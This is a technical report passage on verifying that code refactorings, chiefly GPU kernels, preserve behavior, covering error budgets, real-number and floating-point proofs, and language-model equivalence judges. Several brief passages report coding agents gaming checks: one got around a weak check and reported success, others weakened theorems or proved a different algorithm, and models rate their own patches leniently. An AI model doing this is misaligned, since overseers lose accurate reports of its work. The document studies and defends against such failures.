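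The strict rule is a good first check because a match shows that behavior is preserved for that input, with no need to set a tolerance. When the bits differ or the tool gives no verdict, the developer still has to determine whether any difference matters. equiv's developer acknowledges this and recommends using a human or another technique when the tool gives no verdict.

### Accumulated drift and error budgets

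A test that allows each edit to change a result by 0.1% from the previous version can let through an increase of about 2% over twenty edits (1.001²⁰ − 1). If the changes went up and down at random, the net change would typically be about 0.45%, but a coding agent may repeat the same kind of simplification and push the result in the same direction each time.

Comparing every candidate with a frozen baseline prevents this. The baseline is a fixed version of the program, kept with its compiler, libraries and settings so that it still runs on new inputs. If the limit is a 0.1% difference from the baseline, the second edit in this example already fails. Similarly, Carbin and colleagues always state their accuracy conditions relative to the original program.

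A baseline stays frozen only if developers don't replace it every time a test fails. When they change a result on purpose, they should update the baseline for that result alone and record how far the result has moved since the first version. Otherwise a series of small updates brings the drift back.

Several components may also share one final requirement. If component i can change by τᵢ, and the later steps magnify that change by at most Lᵢ, a safe budget satisfies

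L₁τ₁ + L₂τ₂ + … ≤ e

The drone's arrival point, for example, depends on its heading, the distance flown and its starting position. The operator could divide the allowed 1 meter like this:

| Component | Tolerance | Magnification | Share of the final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 0.0005 radians | 1,000 meters per radian | 0.5 meters |
| Distance flown | 0.3 meters | 1 | 0.3 meters |
| Starting position | 0.2 meters | 1 | 0.2 meters |

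If each component used the full meter, every component test could pass while the drone landed about 2.4 meters away. The total is less than 3 meters because a heading error moves the arrival point sideways, while a distance error moves it along the path. Each share also has to cover all future edits to that component, so an agent that rewrites the heading routine five times gets 0.0005 radians for all five rewrites combined, measured from the baseline.

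The unavoidable error sets a minimum for each share, and the developers can divide the rest according to where they expect changes. They still need to compare the final output with the baseline, because they can rely on the formula only if they know every Lᵢ and no threshold lies between a component and the final result.

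## Can equivalence be proved, and can a proof allow for rounding?

A proof of equivalence covers every input in the domain, including those nobody thinks to test. For floating-point code, a proof can either ignore rounding or reproduce it exactly, but each choice gives an unhelpful result for some changes.

### How a proof compares two versions

The usual way to prove equivalence is to treat the two versions as one combined program with a single input. A person or a tool then looks for a relation between the versions' variables that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and guarantees equal outputs at the end.

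Suppose an agent replaces a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The combined program runs the loop and, after k passes, also evaluates the formula for k. The relation is

total = k(k + 1)/2

and the proof needs three conditions:

1. Before the first pass, k and the total are both 0, so the relation holds.
2. If it holds after k passes, the next pass adds k + 1. The total becomes k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the formula's value for k + 1.
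3. The loop stops at k = n, when the total is n(n + 1)/2, the candidate's output.

The tool gives these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. The solver looks for a counterexample, such as a k for which the relation holds before a pass through the loop but fails after it. If the solver shows that there is none, the versions agree for every n from 0 upward. They disagree for some negative n, such as −3, where the loop never runs and returns 0 but the formula gives 3.

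This proof assumes integers have no size limit, but a signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The formula multiplies before it halves, so it overflows from n = 46,341. The largest value the loop computes is the total itself, so it overflows only from n = 65,536. For the 19,195 values of n from 46,341 to 65,535, only the loop is correct. In Java, where integers wrap around, the formula returns −1,073,716,337 for n = 46,341 instead of 1,073,767,311.

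Tests with n up to 1,000 would all pass, but a solver that models 32-bit arithmetic finds the fault because the second condition fails at k = 46,340. The developer can then limit the domain to n ≤ 46,340 or have the candidate multiply in 64 bits, which makes the two versions agree up to n = 65,535. In C, where signed overflow is undefined, replacing the loop with the formula adds undefined behavior and so isn't a refinement, although the reverse change is.

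Finding the relation is usually the hard part, and because equivalence is undecidable, no algorithm can succeed for every pair of programs. Refactorings are among the easier cases because the two versions resemble each other. Suppose an invoice loop adds price × (1 + tax) for each line, and an agent changes it to compute 1 + tax once before the loop. The relation is that both versions are processing the same line with the same running total, and that the saved value equals 1 + tax. The solver can check this without modeling how the computer rounds, by treating each floating-point operation as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same inputs.

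That stops working if the agent adds up the prices first and multiplies the sum by 1 + tax at the end. The two versions perform different operations, and proving them equivalent requires the distributive law, which doesn't hold in floating-point arithmetic.

Relational logic, which Nick Benton introduced in 2004 as relational Hoare logic, gives rules for reasoning about two programs at once. It covers any pair for which somebody can find a relation. Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, compares a compiler's input with its output after each compilation, so nobody has to prove the whole compiler correct. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed regression verification, which compares successive versions of a program function by function. It assumes that matching calls return equal results and proves that the outputs are equal whenever both versions finish.

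Alive2, the LLVM checker described earlier, uses translation validation to check whether one function refines another. With its limit on loop iterations set to 100, it would report no error in the summation formula for n ≥ 0.

### Volta: proof over the real numbers

Most fast GPU kernels add numbers in a different order from the reference, so a check that modeled floating-point arithmetic exactly would reject them. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing kernels over the real numbers, where order makes no difference. Its tool, Volta, runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so each output element becomes a formula in the inputs. Volta then checks whether the two versions' formulas are always equal.

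Softmax shows how this works. The plain version divides each e^xᵢ by the sum of all the e^xⱼ. The version used in fast attention kernels first subtracts the largest input, M:

e^(xᵢ − M) / Σ e^(xⱼ − M)

Subtracting M divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, e^M, so the result doesn't change. The real kernel is more complicated, because it reads the inputs one at a time and corrects its running sum whenever it finds a new maximum. Volta still proves the two versions equal. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, failed on all three optimized attention kernels that Volta compared with plain attention.

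Volta has to try only one of the many orders in which threads can run. Driscoll and colleagues prove that, for the kernels Volta accepts, every other order gives the same formulas unless there is a data race. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes which goes first. Volta reports data races, and it rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they rely on implicit synchronization that NVIDIA has since withdrawn.

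Solving the equations took less than three minutes for every kernel tested. The tests included a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds until it ran 80% faster than PyTorch's, and three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code. Volta proved all four equivalent to simple references in about a minute or less each.

Volta works only if every array size, branch and memory address is known in advance. It doesn't support square roots, which many normalization kernels use, or the asynchronous memory operations in many of the newest kernels. It also assumes all blocks of threads behave alike, and compares only the first block of each kernel. The convolution's output has 302,500 columns, which don't divide evenly into tiles of 128, so Volta would miss a fault confined to the last, partly filled tile.

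### RESOLVE: simplify first, then prove

Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, handle more complicated kernels by having coding agents simplify them before the proof. Their October 2026 paper describes three stages:

1. **Test for determinism.** RESOLVE runs the compiled kernel several times on the same input, delaying some memory accesses to expose races. The contents of memory must be identical after every run.
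2. **Reduce.** An agent rewrites the reference and the candidate with as little parallelism as possible. RESOLVE accepts a rewrite only if its output matches the original's bit for bit on every test input.
3. **Prove.** Agents translate both simplified kernels into Kuiper, a language for verified GPU programs, and RESOLVE again compares the bits. An agent writes a specification from the reference alone. Agents then prove that both Kuiper programs satisfy it.

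The proof relies on a relation x ≈ r, meaning that the floating-point number x stands for the real number r. If x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then the computed sum of x and y stands for r + s. The same holds for the other basic operations, whatever the number format. Adding the same numbers in two different orders therefore gives results that stand for the same real number, even when their bits differ. The relation doesn't limit how far x can be from r.

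Kuiper's proofs cover the simplified programs, and only tests check that those programs match the real kernels. These tests need no tolerance, but they can miss faults on inputs they don't try. If a kernel goes wrong only on an untested input, an agent may write a simplified version without the fault, and the proof will still succeed.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write an optimized kernel for each of the 100 single-operation problems in KernelBench, and kept asking until every kernel passed the benchmark's tolerance tests. The first stage settled 17 of the 100, and they took 14 of the others through the remaining stages.

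| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Identical bits to the reference in every test | 15 |
| Empty kernel | 2 |
| Proved equivalent | 11 |
| Not proved because Kuiper lacks an operation | 2 |
| Not proved because the kernel uses an approximation | 1 |

The median time for the 14 kernels was 143 minutes, and individual times ranged from 58 to 344 minutes. Writing the specification and proof took most of that time, and agents read a median of 5.5 million tokens at that stage. A check that takes hours suits an optimization system running overnight better than a developer waiting for a result. Fourteen kernels are too few to estimate a success rate for GPU code in general.

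The two empty kernels did no work, yet both had passed the tolerance tests. The test inputs are a more likely cause than the tolerance, which Vedadi Gargary and colleagues blame. One kernel was supposed to compute ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the other hardtanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged. Most of KernelBench's inputs fall in both ranges. If the empty kernels returned their input, they were exactly right, like the fake ReLU kernel described earlier, and even a tolerance of zero would have accepted them. The determinism stage, which takes about a minute and a half per kernel, exposed them without a proof because they never accessed memory.

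That stage caught 92 of 143 planted synchronization faults. Of the 51 it missed, three were in code that never runs and 28 never changed the final output. The other 20 involved threads within the same group of 32, and the tool can't delay those threads separately.

RESOLVE has also checked much larger kernels. It proved the equivalence of three fused kernels for a language model's feed-forward layer, written in three GPU languages. For one of them, the proof relied on its bit-for-bit match with another. The kernels use instructions that other verification tools don't model. In three "mega-kernels", which combine many steps in one launch, RESOLVE found four causes of varying output, including two clear bugs. In one bug, several blocks of threads wrote to the same scratch memory because the address calculation left out the block number.

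Agents repaired all four kernels, but RESOLVE couldn't complete a proof for every repaired version. One of the kernels selects sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. Rounding can decide a near-tie there, so two versions can make different choices even when the values they compare are related by ≈.

### What a real-number proof can't see

A proof over the real numbers can succeed even when a rewrite ruins the output. Suppose an agent simplifies softmax by no longer subtracting M, the largest input. The two formulas are equal, so the proof succeeds. But 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. With an input of 100, the simplified kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the original returns a normal fraction.

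Real-number proofs also miss loss of precision. Volta treats a conversion from 32 bits to 16 as no change at all, and Kuiper's relation applies to any precision, so a kernel that keeps its running sum in 16 bits would pass either proof. Precision faults like this are the kind that KernelBench's tests miss most often, and a real-number proof would not catch them either.

The opposite problem arises when a candidate deliberately uses an approximation. One of RESOLVE's 14 kernels computed the sigmoid function with a Taylor polynomial in place of the exponential. The two functions differ over the real numbers, so they can't be proved equal, and the team rightly counted the kernel as inconclusive. The degree-10 Taylor polynomial for eˣ is accurate to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 1, which is less than the spacing of 32-bit floating-point numbers near that value, but at x = 10 it gives about 12,800 instead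 of 22,026. Whether the replacement is acceptable depends on the input domain and the tolerance, and RESOLVE's proof uses no tolerance.

### Proof over floating-point values

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, October 2026) instead requires exactly equal 32-bit results. An agent writes a GPU kernel for a PyTorch program. An ordinary program, not a language model, then translates the kernel and the PyTorch program into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An SMT solver tries to prove the two equal. If it fails, a second agent has 300 seconds to finish the proof or explain why the kernel is wrong.

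The translation into Lean turns the parallel kernel into a sequential one, which is valid only if the threads don't interfere with each other. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that they don't, using the agent's notes on which memory each thread may read and write. The agent gets up to five rounds, and a kernel succeeds only if both checks pass in the same round.

Browne and colleagues handle functions such as the exponential by leaving them undefined. In the sigmoid kernel, both versions apply an unknown function to −x, then add 1 and take the reciprocal, so they are equal whatever that function does, as long as it is the same in both. When GPT-5.6 Terra used CUDA's faster, less accurate exponential in another kernel, the proof failed. Kuiper gives both exponentials the same specification, so RESOLVE would treat them as interchangeable.

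The table shows how many of 30 KernelBench problems each model solved.

| Kind of problem | Problems | GPT-5.6 Terra: equal / safe / both | Claude Opus 5: equal / safe / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output per input | 11 | 6 / 11 / 6 | 11 / 11 / 11 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 / 6 / 4 | 8 / 5 / 5 |
| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 1 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 3 / 3 |
| Sums over a row or array | 4 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 / 3 |
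| Total | 30 | 18 / 23 / 11 | 30 / 23 / 22 |

Opus 5 produced a kernel with a complete equality proof for every problem, so it fell short only on the safety checks. A safe kernel could still fail these checks. In one case, every memory access was already within bounds, and the check passed once the agent wrote down the array sizes. The experiment took about 9 hours with Opus 5 and 14 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and needed no GPU. But Browne and colleagues chose problems that their translator could handle and ran each model only once, so the totals don't predict performance on other code.

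The criterion is strict enough that it rejected one kernel over the sign of a zero. The kernel ended with a ReLU step, which Opus 5 wrote as "if y is less than 0, return 0; otherwise return y". Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which is not less than 0, so the kernel returned −0 where the reference returns +0. The two zeros compare as equal, so no tolerance test would separate them. They behave differently in division, where 1/−0 is minus infinity, but for most callers this rejection is a false alarm.

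Opus 5 then tried "less than or equal to 0", which matches the reference on every input. The system rejected that too, because neither the solver nor the agent could prove it equivalent to the form in the specification. A proof may fail because the code behaves differently or only because the proof is missing a step, so a reviewer needs to see the counterexample, if there is one.

Other rejections matter more. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax failed in all five rounds because its maximum function ignores NaN, while the reference passes NaN on.

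The larger limitation is that the specification fixes the order of every sum. A kernel that splits a sum among threads and combines the parts would fail, though most fast matrix multiplication works that way. PyTorch's own GPU routines may also add in a different order from the specification, so these proofs don't guarantee that a kernel's results match PyTorch's bit for bit. Browne and colleagues say they aren't trying to produce fast kernels. Their criterion is still close to ideal for a refactoring that should leave the arithmetic unchanged, because any change in rounding then needs an explanation.

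### Adding a tolerance to a proof

The two kinds of proof give different results for the same changes:

| Change to a kernel | Real-number proof (RESOLVE) | Floating-point proof (Lean) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds numbers in a different order | Succeeds | Fails |
| Keeps a sum in 16 bits instead of 32 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Uses a faster, less accurate exponential | Succeeds | Fails |
| Returns −0 instead of 0 | Succeeds | Fails |
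| Replaces the exponential with a polynomial | Fails | Fails |

Developers usually need to know whether the outputs stay within τ, which neither column shows. The rounding bounds described earlier limit the difference between two versions to B₁ + B₂, but only if the versions would agree in exact arithmetic, which a real-number proof can establish. With that proof, the outputs are guaranteed to stay within τ if B₁ + B₂ is no greater than τ.

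By the distributive law, a(b + c) and ab + ac are equal over the real numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, each product in either version goes through two roundings, each with a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴. If all three inputs are between 0 and 1, the exact result is at most 2, so each version's error is at most about 4u. The two outputs can therefore differ by at most about 8u, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. This proves that replacing one expression with the other stays within a tolerance of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all inputs in that range, if we ignore numbers too small for the format to hold at full precision.

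An approximation adds a third term to the error bound, for the difference between the approximation and the exact function. On the domain from −1 to 1, the degree-10 polynomial differs from eˣ by at most 7 × 10⁻⁸, so a tool could add that amount to the rounding bounds and compare the total with the tolerance. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues leave this kind of error budget to future work.

The method is hard to apply to large kernels. Driscoll and colleagues point out that reordering a tensor computation can cause huge errors on contrived inputs, so a worst-case bound is a poor guide to the error in normal use. A practical compromise is to prove equality over the real numbers and then run tests with an error limit calculated for each input, as numoracle does. The proof rules out a wrong formula on every input, but the tests can detect lost precision only on the inputs tried.

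### What must still be trusted

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker will reject it. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it thoroughly. This is a good reason to let agents write proofs. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Mistakes can enter in four other places.

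#### Translation

The Lean proofs cover a translation of the program, and Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they trust that translation. A fixed translator at least makes the same mistake every time, so somebody can find and correct it. Even when a proof covers the source code, the compiler can still change the program's results. NVIDIA's compiler normally uses fused multiply-add, which can change the last bit of a result.

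Proving properties of the compiled program avoids this. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program in machine code. One reason Leip gives for working at that level is that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. Volta works one level higher, on an assembly language that NVIDIA's software still has to translate into machine code.

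#### Specification

Both versions can satisfy a weak specification without being equivalent. For example, if the specification requires only that the program finish without a memory error, a correct kernel and one that returns zeros both satisfy it. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues therefore read all their specifications by hand to confirm that each one determines the exact output.

*The Prover Is the Judge*, a July 2026 study of security software written and proved by coding agents, gives examples of failures that checks can miss. One encoder was correct for only one of its parameter settings, and a key-derivation routine with transposed data passed every proof condition. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

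A refactoring can use the old program as its specification, but the proof has to be about that program and the code that will run. In five cases from *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, agents that could choose their own implementation replaced the reference algorithm with one that was easier to reason about and proved all 250 required properties. When they had to use the reference code, they proved only 201 of the same properties. The researchers picked these cases because the agents had done better with a free choice, so the gap isn't typical, but the cases show that a successful proof may be about a different algorithm.

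An agent can also weaken the theorem. *RAIN* (2026), a system in which agents write proofs for the Rocq proof assistant, rejects a proof if the theorem's statement has changed, if the file contains a command that skips a proof, or if the agent has added an axiom anywhere in the repository. Rocq alone would accept all three. *RAIN* runs these checks instead of relying on the agent's final message. They are exact and take little compute, so there is little reason to leave them out.

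#### Hardware model

A proof assumes that the machine behaves like the proof's model of it. The Lean proofs assume that the reference and the kernel use the same exponential function, which may be false if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. The model can also be stricter than the machine. When Driscoll and colleagues checked the convolution kernel, the Volta checker rejected code that read past the end of a shared array. The code had passed tests because three generations of NVIDIA GPUs returned zeros for those reads and kept running, but nothing guarantees that future GPUs will do the same.

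#### Solver

SMT solvers are large programs that have bugs. When the solver reports that a condition holds, Browne and colleagues accept the result without checking it independently. They check their agent's proofs more strictly, using Lean to verify each step and confirming that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. Existing software can convert a solver's answer into steps that Lean can check, and using it would remove most of the risk from solver bugs.

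### How much proofs cost now

Proving properties of ordinary software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

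That is about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 test programs covered. No one can review proofs of that length by hand, so confidence has to come from the checker, the model and the stated property. Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs and inviting others to verify them. It is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove.

The property is that a test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. It applies to single-threaded programs in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. This is not equivalence, because a library that returned the wrong answer without crashing could satisfy the property unless the test program checked that answer.

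Developers could still use the same kind of proof for refactoring. They could write a test program that runs the reference and the candidate on the same input and asserts that their outputs are equal, or that they differ by no more than τ. A proof that the assertion never fails would show that the candidate meets the acceptance criterion on every input up to the size limit. This test program is the combined program from the start of the section, written as an ordinary fuzz test.

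Such a proof would probably be harder than a no-crash proof, because it depends on every value that affects the output. Anthropic's results show that agents can now produce very long proofs about existing compiled code in weeks, but not how often agents could prove equivalence for a large refactoring. RESOLVE's agents needed more than two hours even for a typical kernel that performs a single operation.

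## Can a language model judge whether two versions are equivalent?

A language model can compare two versions of a program by reading them, which takes less preparation than a proof and works even when nobody can run the code. In the studies with the most realistic changes, good model judges were right about nine times in ten. That is accurate enough for choosing which changes to examine more closely, but not for approving a change without other evidence.

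### Asking for a yes or no

The simplest method is to give a model both programs and a definition of equivalence, and ask for a yes or no. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models this way in *EquiBench*, using 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them labeled equivalent. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall accuracy, 78.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Language | How the two programs differ | Best score in 2025 |
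|---|---|---|
| C | A compiler pass removed some code | 68.8% |
| CUDA, for GPUs | Different loop structure and use of memory | 62.3% |
| x86-64 assembly | A search program found a shorter sequence of instructions | 84.5% |
| Python | Different algorithms for one contest problem | 84.2% |
| Python | Different variable names | 91.5% |
| Python | Different algorithms and variable names | 83.2% |

The models tended to judge programs inequivalent when they looked very different. On the GPU pairs, o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the inequivalent programs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It also missed a small edit with a large effect, calling two programs equivalent after the researchers deleted one of the commands that make threads wait for each other.

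These scores are now mainly of historical interest, partly because many of the labels are wrong. Kachroo and colleagues examined the 400 pairs labeled equivalent in the two categories with different algorithms, and for 216 of them found inputs on which the two programs gave different outputs. The labels came from contest websites, which had accepted some faulty programs. If all those inputs are valid, a perfect judge would score only about 72% on the first of these categories. The 84% for o3-mini therefore includes agreement with wrong labels. So does the 82% that *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) reports for the later o4-mini.

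Models have nearly solved the newer tests of small programs. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) used 4,500 pairs of short Python programs with one to five automatic edits, and the best model judged 99.7% of the pairs correctly. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1-Sol judged all 200 pairs correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 91% correctly. All 200 pairs were equivalent, so a judge that always answered "yes" would also have scored 100%.

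A model can also reach a correct verdict through a false argument. In one pair that Wang and colleagues discuss, both programs draw a row of a fractal. The old program resets two variables at the end of each pixel, and the new one resets them at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but argued that the variables always have the same values in both programs at the top of the outer loop. In fact, in one run, one of them was 0 in the old program and 5 in the new one at that point.

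The explanation would mislead a reviewer who relied on it to understand the change. When Wang and colleagues asked for proofs that software could check, GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded on the first attempt for 94% of the pairs and Opus 5.5 for 54.5%. Many of Opus's failures were only formatting errors, and it reached 97.5% with feedback from the checker. The five models in the study could not replace the checker, because they accepted 27 of the 411 claims in their own proofs that a solver had refuted.

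### Making the judge gather evidence

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had an agent fill in a form before judging whether two patches were equivalent. The agent could search the repository but couldn't run its code. It had to state what each patch changes, trace the relevant tests through both versions, and describe a test whose results differed if it found one. The researchers call this semi-formal reasoning because it follows the structure of a proof but no program checks it.

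In an example from Django, a Python web framework, two patches tried to print the last two digits of a year. One of them called format(), which is normally a built-in Python function. Without the form, the judge treated format() as the built-in function and rated the patches equivalent. With the form, it looked up the definition and found that the file has its own format() function, which expects a date and crashes on a number.

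On 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult, the form raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took almost three times as many steps. On 200 agent-written patches, each compared with a reference patch, the form raised accuracy from 87% to 93%. Asking a single question without giving access to the repository resulted in 86% accuracy.

This study counted two patches as equivalent if the repository's tests gave the same pass or fail results for both. The judge could read those tests, and the reference patch passes them, so the judge was in effect predicting whether the agent's patch would pass too. Under this definition, a patch that differs from the reference only on untested inputs counts as equivalent. Kachroo and colleagues found that such patches are common among agent-written bug fixes. The 93% would probably be lower if the two patches had to agree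 on every valid input.

The remaining errors had three main causes. The judge didn't trace the code far enough, inferred what a library function does from its name, or found a difference and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant. A person could have caught the last kind of mistake if the judge had listed the differences it dismissed.

### FEAgent: separate predictions and a third answer

FEAgent, the system that Kachroo and colleagues built with Claude Opus 4.6, doesn't leave the verdict to a model. It works in five steps:

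1. **Map the programs.** Software turns each version into a graph of its functions, branches, data flow and outside effects, and matches the corresponding parts.
2. **Answer narrow questions.** A model checks, for example, whether both versions reject a zero denominator in the same way. It must cite the code that supports each answer.
3. **Propose inputs.** A model looks for inputs that might expose a difference.
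4. **Predict the behavior.** Two predictors each see one version and work out what it would do with the input. Neither sees the other version or the other prediction, so they can't adjust their answers to agree.
5. **Apply fixed rules.** "Inequivalent" requires a well-supported contradiction or a stable difference between the predictions. "Equivalent" requires evidence for every mandatory comparison. Otherwise the answer is "unclear".

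In one case, a program adds up the first n decimal digits of a fraction. The old version uses long division, while the new one divides in floating point and reads the digits from the printed result. For 10/3 and 16 digits, the old version returns 48 and the new one returns 50, because a tiny rounding error in the quotient makes the last printed digit 5 instead of 3. FEAgent generated this input, and running both programs confirmed the difference.

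Kachroo and colleagues found the labels unreliable, so they don't report an overall accuracy. FEAgent didn't confirm the label for 230 of 1,200 EquiBench pairs. The researchers ran the programs in those pairs and confirmed a difference in 216. Among the agent-written bug fixes, FEAgent flagged 109 patches, and execution confirmed 94 (86%).

The FEAgent paper also doesn't give a separate rate for "unclear" answers. The 230 pairs include those answers, so FEAgent abstained on at most 19% of the EquiBench pairs. The researchers didn't systematically run the programs in the cases FEAgent accepted, so the number of missed faults is unknown. They also didn't test the system without its graphs or separate predictors, so the results don't show which parts helped.

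### What 93% accuracy means in use

Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 changes and is right about 93% of the faulty ones and 93% of the correct ones. How useful its flags are depends heavily on how many of the changes are faulty.

| | 20% of changes are faulty | 2% of changes are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 1,860 | 186 |
| Faulty changes accepted | 140 | 14 |
| Correct changes flagged | 560 | 686 |
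| Correct changes accepted | 7,440 | 9,114 |
| Share of accepted changes that are faulty | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| Share of flags that are false | 23% | 79% |

When only 2% of changes are faulty, correct changes outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1, so most of a judge's flags will be false even if it wrongly flags only 7% of correct changes. For at least half the flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag no more than 1.9% of correct changes.

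The flags would still save work, because a reviewer could find 186 of the 200 faults by reading 872 flagged changes instead of all 10,000. If the judge were right 86% of the time, the accuracy found with a single question in Ugare and Chandra's study, the reviewer would read 1,544 flagged changes, 89% of them false alarms, and find 172 faults.

Real judges are rarely equally accurate on both kinds of change. On the difficult patches, Ugare and Chandra found that the judge with the form recognized 93.0% of equivalent pairs but only 82.9% of inequivalent ones. If 20% of changes were faulty, 4.4% of the changes this judge accepted would be faulty, compared with 1.8% for a judge that was 93% accurate on both kinds. Sun and colleagues found the opposite imbalance for o4-mini on Python programs, where it correctly judged 80% of equivalent pairs and 93% of inequivalent ones.

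A score based only on faulty changes can't fill in the table, because it doesn't measure false flags. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* reports that GPT-5.4 caught 93.8% of 226 real bugs introduced by automatic refactoring tools. But 185 of those bugs stop the program from compiling, so a compiler would catch them. If all 14 of GPT-5.4's misses were among the other 41 bugs, which change behavior, it caught only 27 of those. A team can measure both error rates on its own code by giving the judge some mutants and some refactorings known to be correct.

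Asking the judge for an input that exposes the difference makes false flags much easier to handle. A program can run both versions on that input and drop the flag if the results match, as they did for 14 of FEAgent's 109 flags. A person then reviews mainly real differences and decides whether they were intended. This step can't catch changes the judge wrongly accepts, because the judge supplies no such input for them.

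### Does the judge share the writer's mistakes?

A coding agent often reviews its own work in the conversation where it wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes models more lenient. In the study, models wrote patches for real bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. They rated a passing patch above a failing one about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, 92% in a follow-up response, and 89% in the same response as the patch. Rating in the same conversation raised the scores of wrong patches more than those of correct ones.

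The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written a patch made little difference when the patch appeared in a new conversation. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. The bias was often weaker or absent when a model rated another model's patch in the same layout, so a developer who tests a judge only on other models' code could overestimate how well it reviews its own. The models were from 2025 or earlier and the tasks were short, so the effect may differ in size in long sessions with newer agents. Starting a new conversation for the review is an easy precaution regardless.

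Starting a new conversation doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model's knowledge. In the Django example, the patch's author and the judge without the form made the same assumption about format(). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Its main evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so the overlap may differ for code.

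A second judge is less useful if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Two judges that each miss 7% of faults would both miss only about 0.5% if their errors were independent, but still 7% if they always missed the same faults. Kachroo and colleagues acknowledge that FEAgent's two predictors can share a mistaken assumption even though they work separately. Running the code avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about what a function does.

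### Have judges been tested on tolerances?

None of these studies tested whether a model can tell if two versions agree within a stated numerical tolerance. EquiBench's GPU category comes closest. It defines two programs as equivalent if they give the same mathematical result, "disregarding floating-point rounding errors", but it sets no tolerance, and its inequivalent pairs involve different calculations rather than slight differences in precision. FEAgent allows a tolerance for floating-point results, but Kachroo and colleagues report no test of that feature.

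Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*. They gave 17 models short C programs with specific inputs and asked which kinds of numerical error would occur. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Recent models scored above 0.90. The average over all 17 was 0.83 for division by zero but only 0.61 for cancellation, a common reason that two correct versions disagree.

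Recognizing an error isn't enough to determine its size. Taldir and colleagues note that most of the subtractions marked as cancellation did not damage the final output. Similarly, a judge may identify that a rewritten kernel keeps a sum in 16 bits instead of 32, but whether the result stays within τ depends on the number of terms and their values. Software such as numoracle can calculate this for each input. The judge is more useful for pointing out the 16-bit sum and suggesting inputs on which it would matter.

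### Using a judge as a first filter

A language model judge is most useful when other checks can't be run or would miss a difference. Kachroo and colleagues designed FEAgent partly for programs that depend on obsolete, licensed or unsafe systems, where running both versions may be impossible. A judge can also detect a lost side effect that no test observes. In one Django bug fix, the agent's patch and the reference patch both returned nothing, but only the agent's patch limited cache clearing to the default database.

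Saving money is a weaker reason to use a model judge when the tests already run. The judge that reached 93% took an average of 38 steps per patch, which may cost more than running an existing test suite. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* suggests screening changes with a cheap model that runs locally and sending uncertain or risky ones to a stronger model. This saves money, but a fault that the cheap model confidently accepts never reaches the stronger one. Risky changes should therefore go to the stronger model regardless of the cheap model's verdict.

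The main argument against relying on a judge alone is that when it accepts a change, it leaves little evidence to check. A passing test at least shows that the two versions agree on one input. A judge can accept a large rewrite because it overlooked a missing condition, as agents did in most of assay's sessions, or because a comment made the change sound reasonable, as in Heumann's game project.

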